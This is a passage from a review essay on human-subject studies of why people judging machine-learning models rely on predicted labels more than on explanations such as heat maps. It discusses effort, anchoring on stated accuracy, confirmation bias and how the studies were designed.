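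Outputs can therefore help people find a defect about as well as explanations do, even when the defect doesn't cause obvious mistakes. But the grid gave people far more information than four dogs with breed names, because it showed the model's certainty and had enough images to reveal a tendency. Even so, about 40% of the people who used it missed the colour bias. Some dismissed colour because they could see blue animals of both kinds, not realising that a model can use a feature that only makes one answer more likely.

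### Information that people did not use

The main objection to the view that wrong labels are better evidence is that the heat maps in the 2020 dog study probably did contain the information testers needed. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely such maps matched the misleading background. For one comparison, they drew an ideal map that gave all the importance to the background. They used an index of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and a random map scored almost 0. Thirteen of the fifteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

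The other comparison used the ideal map weighted by the model's own heat map for the scenery with no animal in it. All fifteen methods now scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the three that the testers saw scored 0.83 to 0.85. If the maps highlighted the background so clearly, testers who did not reject the model apparently missed good evidence.

These figures come from the birds-and-dogs model, not the one that the testers judged, and they describe only maps from a defective model. Calculating a likelihood ratio would require knowing how often and how strongly a sound model's maps also emphasise the background. A similarity of 0.85 would be strong evidence of a defect if sound models scored 0.2, but almost no evidence if they scored 0.8.

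Adebayo and colleagues did compare models for another defect, mislabelled training images. For each image, they compared the maps from a model that had learned the right label with those from a model that had learned the wrong one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so someone looking for mislabelled images would learn little from the maps.

Cardozo and colleagues tested more directly how much information explanations contain. They trained 100 models that relied on a spurious signal, such as a stripe or a small square, and 100 that did not. They trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it, then tested it on explanations from models not used in its training. The classifier's accuracy is the explainer divergence score, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

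Heat maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of simple computer-generated shapes, and between 0.99 and 1.00 on another. If the classifier makes both kinds of mistake equally often, an accuracy of 0.8 gives one map a likelihood ratio of about 4. Four independent maps would together have a ratio of 256, compared with 5 in the invented example. Heat maps were therefore much better evidence for this classifier than in that example.

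The reply is that a computer can measure signals that a person may be unable to read. The classifier had learned from the explanations of 140 models whose condition was known, whereas a tester might never have seen a heat map from a defective model. It could also detect the defect in maps where people would see no sign of it. Cardozo and colleagues looked separately at images that did not contain the stripe and belonged to a category unconnected with it. When they used artificial maps that highlighted the stripe whenever a perfect explanation would, the classifier scored 0.49 on these images, as expected. With real maps for models trained on the stripe, it scored 0.69 on one set of shapes and almost 1.00 on the other, so it must have been using something other than a visible highlight on the stripe.

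Adebayo and colleagues found a similar gap between measurement and appearance when they compared maps of the same pictures of clothes from two models, one trained to recognise clothes and the other handwritten digits. With the plain gradient method, the maps had a visual similarity of 0.70, yet the two models' rankings of the pixels by importance were almost completely unrelated. A computer can easily detect that difference, but a person might think the two maps look much the same.

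This reply works well for signals that nobody could see, but less well for the dogs in front of canyons. Many testers complained about those maps, so they had noticed the relevant evidence, and the question is whether they gave it enough weight.

Whether a tester can reasonably stay undecided depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. In the invented example, four odd maps and no evidence from the labels left a 36% probability that the model was defective. The tester should then refuse to approve the model if selling a defective one would do more than about 1.8 times as much harm as selling a sound one would do good. Staying undecided may be reasonable for a dog-breed app, but the same weak evidence would justify holding back a program that reads chest X-rays.

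## The view that reading explanations is not worth the effort

One view is that people judge a model by its predictions because explanations take too much work to read, even when they contain useful evidence. For example, a tester can check at a glance whether a model has named the right dog breed. To use heat maps, the tester has to compare the coloured area with the outline of the dog in each of four photographs, then work out what the pattern means for future photographs.

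### Habit or calculation

One version of the account comes from dual-process theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pioneered. The theory distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate analysis (System 2). Fast thinking relies on rules of thumb, such as "the answers are right, so the model works". On this version, people skip the analysis without deciding to. They form an impression and begin analyzing only if something makes them stop and think.

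In the other version, people weigh costs against benefits. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, take this idea from behavioural economics. They propose that people compare the effort of checking an AI's answer with what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. In its simplest form, the idea is that a person reads an explanation when

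p × r × B > C

Here p is the probability that the AI is wrong, r is the probability that reading the explanation leads the person to correct the error, B is the value of a right answer, and C is the effort of reading the explanation.

Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and reading the explanation always lets the person correct the error. Reading is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents. For someone who values time at 20 cents a minute, a 15-second explanation costs 5 cents and is worth reading, but a one-minute explanation costs 20 cents and is not. If a right answer earns only 1 cent, reading is worth 0.2 cents, so even the short explanation is not worth reading.

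When a tester judges a whole model, p is the probability that a verdict based on the labels alone would be wrong. After four wrong labels, p is close to zero, so the tester has no reason to read the heat maps. After four right labels, p is higher, but r may be low for a tester who has never seen a heat map from a defective model. B is also small in an experiment, because the dog app will not be sold to customers.

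If people weigh the effort of reading an explanation against the benefit, a bigger reward or an easier explanation should make them read more. A reward should matter less if they skip explanations out of habit, although it might prompt some of them to think harder.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost-benefit version with an AI-assisted decision task. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. As an explanation, some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of directions. The AI was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

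The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Someone choosing exits at random would score 25%. The five studies had 731 participants in all, but the second and third reused data from earlier ones, so the participant counts in the table add up to more than 731.

| Study | People | What varied | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, and whether people saw a highlighted route | The route reduced it in hard mazes, with no detectable effect in easy or medium ones |
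| 2 | 340 | Highlighted route or written directions | Lower with the highlighted route, in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286 | How obvious the display made the AI's mistakes, in hard mazes | Lowest, at 0%, with the most obvious display |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze, in hard mazes | Lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Size of the maze, and type of explanation | Not the outcome: the study measured how much pay people gave up for an explanation |

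The first study fits the idea that people use an explanation when it saves them work. A 10-by-10 maze is easy to solve, so a highlighted route saves little. In a 50-by-50 maze, following the highlighted route until it hits a wall is much quicker than searching for the exit. The researchers had also expected the route to help in the medium mazes, but they detected no benefit there.

The second study is the best evidence that effort matters. The written directions described the same route as the highlighting, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. Those who had the directions accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. Since the directions and the highlighting gave the same information, the difference between their results probably came from the effort needed to use them.

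In the third study, one display stopped the line where it reached a wall, and another turned the rest of the line blue. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion. But that group had only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions, so this result is based on 45 decisions.

In the fourth study, the larger bonus reduced overreliance, but the researchers report this for people with and without explanations combined, so it is weaker evidence about explanations than it seems. Participants may have just tried harder to solve the mazes themselves. The result shows that people check an AI's answers more carefully when more is at stake, but not whether they do so by reading explanations.

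The fifth study used pay to measure how much people valued saving effort. Participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and solving one with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the lower offer to find the amount at which the participant valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more (just under two cents) for a highlighted route than for written directions.

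A route through a maze is an unusual explanation, however, because anyone who follows a wrong route to a wall can see that the suggestion is unsupported. When a heat map highlights a canyon, the tester must still reason about what the model will do elsewhere before drawing a conclusion. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know whether their results extend to the highlights that commonly accompany image classifiers, or to high-stakes decisions.

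### How long people spend on explanations

The maze studies measured what people accepted but not what they looked at. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports data on time from another AI-assisted decision task. The 283 participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice from the student's records, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation of which facts had influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text, while the other 72 saw none.

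In the second round of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that went against both the data and the AI. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The researchers also found that people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. That figure may include people who had no explanation to read, since it fits the times for the whole sample, whose median final decision took 5.9 seconds.

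Spillner and colleagues first took the failed test as a sign that almost nobody had taken the study seriously, but later decided that they had hidden the instruction too well. The instruction was also in the easiest case, where everybody's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it. The test therefore shows only that people don't closely read an explanation that supports an answer they already have, not that they ignore explanations in general.

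Decision times also support this view. Participants took only 54% as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people look closely at an explanation only when the AI's answer surprises them. Disagreement raises p in the inequality because it is a sign that either the participant or the AI is wrong.

If testers behave in the same way, they will study explanations least when a model gets correct labels by relying on the background, because correct labels don't surprise them, even though this is when they most need explanations. The 2020 dog study is some evidence against this prediction, since many testers noticed its model's odd maps. However, those testers were told to use the maps and had no wrong labels to distract them.

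Slower decisions were not more accurate. Final choices were right 75.1% of the time when people took under two seconds and 66.8% when they took over 20. People probably took longer over students who were harder to judge, so this doesn't mean that reading was harmful, but it does suggest that hurrying did little to reduce accuracy. People's accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards, and anyone who had accepted every suggestion without reading anything would have scored 73%.

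Participants did pay some attention to the explanations. They took about twice as long with highlighting as with no explanation, and four times as long with text. Texts and bar charts also made them more likely to abandon their first choice when the AI disagreed. People with no experience of AI who read the texts switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. They had evidently taken in enough of the texts to be persuaded, but still could not tell good suggestions from bad ones.

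### Clicks and eye movements

Most people who have to open explanations themselves do so often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes a decision task in which participants had to click buttons to see an AI's evidence for and against an answer. Of 91 participants, 57 opened evidence in all four rounds. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), 24 users of a tutoring program could ask why it had given them a hint. On average they did so for three-quarters of the hints, though this varied widely between people. A later study, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), displayed the first page of the explanation automatically to some users. They went on to open more pages than other users did, and eye tracking showed that they paid more attention to the explanations overall. That comparison included only 30 people, so the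 evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the idea that small amounts of effort put people off.

Reading an explanation can leave less attention for other things. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study in which people reviewed an AI's advice about a hospital rota. When the advice came with explanations, people looked more at the advice and less at the rota. The rota's median share of their gaze fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The paper interprets this as a reduced need to check the rota by eye, but it could equally mean that people checked less than they should have.

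In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study closer to model debugging, people used a tool to assess whether a model was fair. Some hurried through the tutorial without opening the explanations, while others explored everything. How much participants pointed and clicked did not correlate with how well they understood the model, perhaps because confused people open as many explanations as curious ones. The people who hurried did not already understand the tool, and several were overconfident. They may have weighed the effort of reading the explanations against the benefit, but underestimated how much they had left to learn.

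### Practitioners who settle for good enough

Bounded rationality is the idea that people make reasonable decisions within the limits of their time, information and mental capacity. They often satisfice, meaning they accept the first option that seems good enough instead of searching for the best. Bounded rationality has elements of both versions of the effort account, since satisficing saves effort but usually relies on rules of thumb.

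Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of behaviour in *Interpreting Interpretability*, using a task close to model debugging. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, along with charts explaining it, and arranged for six common problems to arise. On average, participants identified 2.5 of them. For one problem, the researchers changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which caused a spike at that age in the charts. One participant read the explanation and noticed the spike but did not go on to ask what caused it, remarking, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

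The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, who rated whether the model was ready for deployment. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but their deployment ratings did not differ significantly from the others'. Like many of the dog testers, they seem to have noticed something odd without rejecting the model.

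Lack of effort is only one possible reason. For each kind of chart, fewer than 6% of the participants accurately described what the scores meant, despite having a tutorial, and about half did not understand the chart at all. Someone who doesn't understand a chart may study it for a long time and still miss a defect.

In a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (*Interpretability Gone Bad*, 2024) gave 119 machine-learning practitioners similar income data and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Some participants had static charts from one of two explanation tools, and others had one of two interactive tools. The rest had neither and could see how the model worked only by writing code.

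| Provided with the model | Average time | Reported effort (1 to 7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 19.7 minutes | 4.2 | 59% |
| Static charts | 3.9 and 4.6 minutes | 3.3 and 3.5 | 44% and 42% |
| Interactive tools | 3.3 and 4.6 minutes | 4.5 and 4.7 | 41% and 42% |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would be right 40% of the time. People with explanation tools did barely better. The researchers had included wrong options that looked right at a quick glance. In one question, for example, people saw a chart for one person and had to say what the model had predicted. A large negative bar for the model's starting score made a low income look likely, but the positive bars added up to more.

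The results for static charts fit satisficing well, since people spent less time, reported less effort and made more mistakes. The results for interactive tools fit less well, because people found the tools at least as much work as writing code and still did badly. People without a tool needed time to find and write code, which may have taught them about the data, so the experiment cannot show how much of their advantage came from thinking harder about the same evidence.

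### Ease and stakes in model debugging

If people don't use explanations because reading them takes effort, easier explanations should help testers find defects. The maze studies support this for AI-assisted decisions, but the evidence from debugging is mixed. In the 2022 dog study, the warning about spurious signals should have made the heat maps easier to interpret, but it did not lower the defective model's median rating. The warning lowered the rating only with concept scores, which may be easier to read than heat maps but also contain different information. A debugging study closer to the maze studies would present the same evidence about a model in an easy format and a hard one.

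Making an explanation easier to use can also lead people to stop sooner. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, participants who found their setup more usable reported less effort and used fewer hints. Stopping early is harmless in a maze, where a glance at the blue line shows the mistake, but it is a disadvantage when the first impression of a chart is wrong or when a tester has to work out why a model is relying on a canyon.

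There is less evidence on the effect of stakes. Neither dog experiment compared different rewards, and Kaur and colleagues gave every participant the same $25 gift card. They think bonuses for good performance might have improved the results, but would have to be large to matter to practitioners with full-time jobs.

Outside experiments, high stakes often come with little time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to engage with explanations of predictions for individual patients and instead wanted evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. This preference fits both the cost-benefit version and the view that a model's record is better evidence than its explanations.

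## The view that early predictions and stated accuracy anchor the judgment

A tester who does read the heat maps may already have formed an opinion of the model from the breed names it predicted, or from an accuracy figure the company quoted. If the tester anchors on that opinion, the maps will change it too little. In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration of anchoring, people had five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in the opposite order gave a median of 512.

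Applied to machine-learning models, the idea covers three claims that people often run together:

- The first predictions a person sees create an impression that later evidence barely changes.
- A stated accuracy figure has the same effect.
- A visible label leads people to read the explanation as support for it. This is confirmation bias, which *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), quoting the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, describes as seeking or interpreting evidence "in ways that are partial to existing beliefs".

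Each claim needs a different test. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order, so if people reach different conclusions when the same evidence is reordered, they are weighing it with bias. A stated accuracy figure is evidence and should have some influence, so a test of its effect would check whether it keeps too much influence once people have seen how the model performs. A test of confirmation bias would check whether people find the same explanation more convincing beside a label they already accept.

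### Seeing strengths or weaknesses first

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, varied whether people saw an AI tool's strengths or its weaknesses first. They asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff were following eight rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards, by searching 30 cooking videos with a tool that recognised objects and actions. Four of the rules involved things the tool detected reliably, such as carrots, and four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. About half the students also saw explanations, which marked the parts of the video behind the tool's answer and listed what it had detected there.

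Students who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors about the rules. Order accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors. Explanations had no detectable effect on errors. They also did not detectably change the effect of order, which the researchers had predicted they would reduce or remove.

The difference in errors is not clear evidence of anchoring, because someone who has checked four rules and found the tool reliable has a good reason to check the fifth less carefully. The students' later estimates are better evidence, since by then everyone had worked through all the rules. Compared with students who had started with the tool's strengths, those who had started with its weaknesses underestimated how well it detected the things it was good at, and were less confident in these estimates. This comparison is still imperfect, because the students chose their own searches and may not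 have seen the same evidence. Order made no detectable difference to their estimates of the tool's weaknesses.

A poor first impression may also discourage people from reading explanations. Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first reported using the explanations less. Students who had explanations were more confident than those without when predicting what the tool would detect in new images, but both groups were right about 60% of the time.

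Nourani and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the tool's overall accuracy, which is closer to judging a whole model, but they do not report the answers. They describe an earlier experiment in which a bad first impression lowered trust among people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust as they went. If that holds for dogs, testers who know the breeds would be more prone to anchoring than those who don't.

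### Giving the AI's answer too much weight

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, offer a mathematical model of biased updating. A person has to choose between two answers, such as whether a student will pass or fail a class. The odds the person ends up with are

final odds = (ratio from the case)^α × (ratio from the AI's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The two ratios are likelihood ratios, and the prior odds are what the person believed beforehand. Someone who weighs everything correctly has α = β = γ = 1. Anchoring on the AI's answer means β > 1, and confirmation bias means γ > 1.

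Suppose the prior odds are even, the student's record favours failure by 3 to 1, and the AI predicts a pass. An AI that is right two-thirds of the time has a likelihood ratio of 2, so an unbiased person should still predict failure, at odds of 3 to 2. If β is 2, the AI's ratio becomes 2² = 4, and the person predicts a pass, at odds of 4 to 3.

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether extra time weakens the anchor, since adjusting takes effort and people tend to stop once an answer seems plausible. In their study, 47 people predicted whether students would pass, with an AI's help. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases to match that figure, although its accuracy on the test set was only 66.5%. In eight of the next 36 cases, they reversed a correct AI answer. Participants rejected these reversed answers 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and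 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time under either time limit.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that trained pathologists also relied more on an AI's suggestions when they were under time pressure. But in the first experiment, extra time would help people even if they were not anchored, because they could read more of the student's record. That experiment had no group without the AI's answer, so it could not separate this benefit from a reduction in anchoring.

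A second experiment, with 479 people, included such a group. The most useful cases are those in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its answer:

| What participants had | Time per case | Correct when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI answer | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI answer | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI answer and a note that its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

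Seeing the AI's answer strongly biased people towards it, and extra time alone made almost no difference. A note about confidence helped somewhat, but people who saw the note still did much worse than those who never saw the answer.

Calling this pull a bias is harder to justify. Collins questions whether the term fits the experiments in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*. Participants had heard that the AI was 85% accurate and had seen practice cases that confirmed it. An AI with that accuracy has a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. In the example above, an unbiased person who believed the figure would therefore predict a pass, at odds of 5.7 to 3. This means that someone misinformed about the AI's accuracy behaves just like someone who knows it and is anchored. Following the AI also did little or no harm to overall accuracy. Across all cases, participants who saw the AI's answers were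 right between 61% and 61.9% of the time, compared with 61.9% for those who didn't.

### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether a stated accuracy figure keeps its influence. In the experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether a speed dater would want to see their date again. They made each prediction before seeing the model's and could then change their answer. Some participants received no accuracy figure, while others read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large data set. All of them saw the same model predictions. After 20 cases, they learned that the model had got 80% of those cases right, and then did 20 more.

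The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before this feedback, and 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

The remaining influence need not be a bias. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 predictions right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% doesn't refute a claim of 90%. It is reasonable to keep giving the claim some weight, especially as it came from a much larger test.

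Yin and colleagues then tried more extreme scores with another 757 people, who read that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. When the model got all of the first 20 cases right, the stated accuracy still had an effect afterwards. When it got only 11 right, the researchers detected no effect. An unbiased person would respond in roughly this way, because a model with 90% accuracy would do that badly less than once in 10,000 tries.

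In a third experiment, 1,042 people read that the model's accuracy was either 50% or 90%. This time the stated figure still affected how often they followed the model, even after they saw it get only 11 of 20 cases right. This is the best evidence of anchoring in these experiments, because that score made an accuracy of 90% very unlikely. However, participants may have assumed that the 20 cases were unusually hard. The observed score also changed their behaviour a good deal, whichever figure they had read.

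In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave 1,224 people the same kind of task with a confidence score beside each prediction. In the groups whose model scored 55% on the first 20 cases, stating an accuracy of 90% instead of 60% still raised the rate of switching to the model's answer by 5.5 percentage points before people learned that score. Once they learned it, the score had a particularly large effect on their trust. Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people relied too much on a score from only 20 cases, which is the opposite of sticking to the first information they received.

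None of these experiments included explanations, so they cannot show whether an accuracy figure would outweigh a heat map that revealed a defect.

### A discriminatory model with 93.7% accuracy

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) came closer to that situation. Its model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass, regardless of grades or any other factor. Because most graduates pass, the model was 93.7% accurate. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate, but participants did not learn this.

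The 83 participants first saw the model's prediction for each of eight candidates and judged whether the candidate would pass the exam. They then rated the model as a whole. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and some information about who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results. All the added material was correct, but the researchers deliberately left out anything that would have revealed the model's dependence on race and gender, such as scores for the importance of each feature.

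| Display | People | Agreed with the model | Trust score | Racial fairness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barest | 28 | 69.5% (first two groups combined) | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| With accuracy statistics | 27 | 69.5% (first two groups combined) | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| With everything | 28 | 82.6% | 25.3 | 4.8 |

Accuracy statistics alone had little clear effect. Agreement with the model and satisfaction with the explanation were significantly higher only among people who saw everything. When the model was wrong, those people followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups. They also had significantly higher trust scores than people who saw the barest display, but the trust scores of the group that saw only the accuracy statistics did not differ significantly from either group's.

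Only perceived racial fairness seems to have changed with the accuracy statistics. It rose from 3.9 to 4.8, with no further rise when people saw everything. Correll and colleagues report a significant difference across the three groups (p = 0.035), but no separate comparison of the first two. They found no significant differences in ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics.

Of the 28 participants who saw the display with the least information, 12 noticed problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. The defect was visible in the labels, but only as a pattern across several candidates. Only three of the 83 participants identified part of what the model relied on, and nobody identified all of it.

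The experiment shows that irrelevant information can make a bad model look better, which is not the same as anchoring. People saw the added material on the same screen as the prediction, and the researchers did not vary the order. The material may have distracted people or impressed them by its quantity. Someone impressed by 93.7% may also not have had the 94.8% figure to compare it with, and so had no reason to adjust.

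### Reading explanations as support

If people interpret an explanation as support for a label they accept, they should overlook the explanation's faults when they agree with the label. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on judgments of single AI answers. Each of 800 people read an AI's verdict on whether some behaviour was morally acceptable, along with its written explanation. The researchers had planted a flaw in many of the explanations. People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (r = −0.29), and agreement correlated strongly with trust (r = 0.82).

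Park and colleagues conclude that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less, but the correlation could also arise because finding a flaw makes people less inclined to agree. The experiment gives some support to the second possibility. Average agreement was 4.21 out of 7 when the reasoning was sound and 3.38 when it contained invented details, so faults in an explanation did change people's opinion of the answer. Missing steps were harder to spot; only 39% of people noticed them, and average agreement fell only to 4.00.

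*HIVE* (2021) found that people who saw a prediction with an explanation tended to believe the prediction was correct even when it was wrong, and describes this as confirmation bias. However, the study hid the category names, so people were not interpreting the explanation using a label they recognised. It also compared the results with chance rather than with a group that saw no explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations caused the belief.

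People may also judge an explanation by whether it matches what they expected to see. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) calls this "explanation confirmation bias", and its researchers noticed it in themselves when choosing heat maps for their study. Their participants rated human-made maps above ones from Integrated Gradients, but only when the answer was correct.

This kind of bias can help a tester. Someone who expects a map to highlight the dog will object when it highlights the canyon, and many testers in the 2020 dog study did object, even though the labels were probably right. That result is evidence against the strong claim that a correct label makes people see any explanation as support. It is consistent with the weaker claim that people notice the odd map but excuse it because the label is right. The bias would do more harm if a map highlighted both the dog and the tag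 the model really relied on, because the map would then look much as the tester expected.

### Order effects in a debugging task

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether order affects people's opinion of a whole model. In its two experiments, 713 people in total did a debugging task in which they corrected a model's explanations and then rated the model. Each blurred photograph contained a face, which the fictitious model had detected, and a box showed which part of the photograph had led to that answer. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. A misplaced box meant that the model was right for the wrong reason, as with the background-dependent dog model.

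In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and the box was in the right place in 60% of them. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. Afterwards, participants rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness on a seven-point scale.

If first impressions anchored the judgment, the group that saw the good explanations first should have given the highest rating. The average ratings were 3.06 when the model improved, 3.11 when it stayed the same and 3.13 when it got worse, and differences this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.909). With about 120 people in each group, starting with good explanations is unlikely to have raised the rating by more than about a third of a point.

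The order of the errors did have a small effect on behaviour. When the photograph was hard and the model's box was misplaced, participants' own boxes overlapped the model's by 19% if most errors had come early and by 24% if most had come late. Early errors seem to have made people slightly less willing to follow the model when they were unsure.

In the second experiment, the researchers told 354 people that they had updated the model between two sessions. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group, but in the second session 60% were correct for everyone. The groups' final ratings were again almost the same, at 3.38, 3.43 and 3.34, and their agreement with the model in the second session did not differ significantly. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

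These results conflict with those of Nourani and colleagues, perhaps because of the task. Pesenti and colleagues' participants had to respond to every explanation, so they could not form an impression from the first few and ignore the rest. It is also easier to see that a box has missed a face than to work out what a highlighted canyon implies. Because the predictions were always right, the experiment varied the order of good and bad explanations, not whether people saw predictions or explanations first.

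None of these studies shows that early predictions or a stated accuracy figure lead people to approve a defective model despite an explanation that reveals the defect. A direct test could show people the background-dependent dog model's labels and heat maps, with some seeing the labels first and others the maps first. If labels anchor the judgment, testers who see them first should rate the model higher, even though both groups see the same evidence. Telling half of each group that the model is 95% accurate would show whether that figure still influences people who have seen the maps highlight the canyon.

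## The view that the studies ask a question labels can answer

A tester who approves a model after seeing four correct breed names may be properly answering the question they were given. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether the model was "ready to be sold to customers", which most people would take to mean whether it works. Correct names suggest that it does. A heat map shows how it works, which may seem irrelevant to someone thinking about customers. On this view, people rely on predictions partly because of how the experiments were designed, and they would use explanations more if researchers asked a different question about the same model.

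### How much the labels could settle

A tester in the 2020 experiment could ignore the heat maps, approve every model that named the dogs correctly and reject the rest. This tester would judge four of the five models correctly, approving the sound one and rejecting the three with visibly wrong labels, and would be wrong only about the one that relied on the background. Even perfect use of the maps could therefore add only one correct verdict.

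Guo and colleagues recommend that researchers do a similar check before any experiment by estimating the theoretic value. Researchers can do this because the value depends on the decision and the information about each case, not on the explanation. If the value is small, no explanation can help much. In their example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, it was about a quarter of the score an ideal doctor could reach without information about the patient, which left room for explanations to help.

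The subject of the dog study also made the labels easy to judge, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why people relied on them. The guide to the ten breeds added to the problem by helping even testers who had never seen a Newfoundland check the labels.

When asked about a sale, people can also notice a defect and approve the model anyway, as happened in Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies.

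### What the reviewers proposed

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues and published the reviews. One reviewer suggested either letting participants choose several reasons for a rating or showing them only correct predictions.

Letting participants give several reasons would show more accurately how many of them considered the maps as well as the labels. It would probably not change their ratings, so it matters for the claim that people ignored the maps, but not for the finding that they rejected models with wrong labels.

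The reviewer suggested showing only correct predictions, so that testers could not find defects just by checking the labels. The researchers replied that a study of debugging has to include wrong predictions, and the reviewer answered that people can also debug a model whose predictions are right for the wrong reasons. Following the suggestion would have meant dropping most of the defects and keeping only the comparison between the sound model and the background-dependent one. The 2020 study already includes that comparison, and in it testers mostly cited the maps, as one would expect if the reviewer is right.

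A second reviewer thought the study had neglected what participants knew about machine learning, what they knew about the training data, and how the researchers had explained the maps to them. The reviewer noted that someone who knows machine learning would be wary of spurious correlations. Most of the testers had some experience of the field, so general inexperience is unlikely to be the main problem. Ignorance of the training data is a better explanation. A highlighted canyon would alarm a tester who knew that every beagle in the training data stood in front of one, but other testers would just find it odd. The researchers replied that they had introduced participants to the training data, though presumably they did not mention the pairing of breeds and backgrounds, because that would have revealed the defect.

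The same reviewer thought the main result was already known, because earlier studies had found that people working with an AI follow its predictions and ignore its explanations. But the people in those studies were using an AI to help them make decisions, so their behaviour does not establish what people do when their job is to judge the model.

### Asking what the model relies on

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, asked people directly what a defective model was using to make its predictions. They trained an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

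The participants in this model debugging task were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the model's predictions and no explanations. The model was right about eight, but it labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions after seeing the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that alters parts of an input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

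| Students who | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

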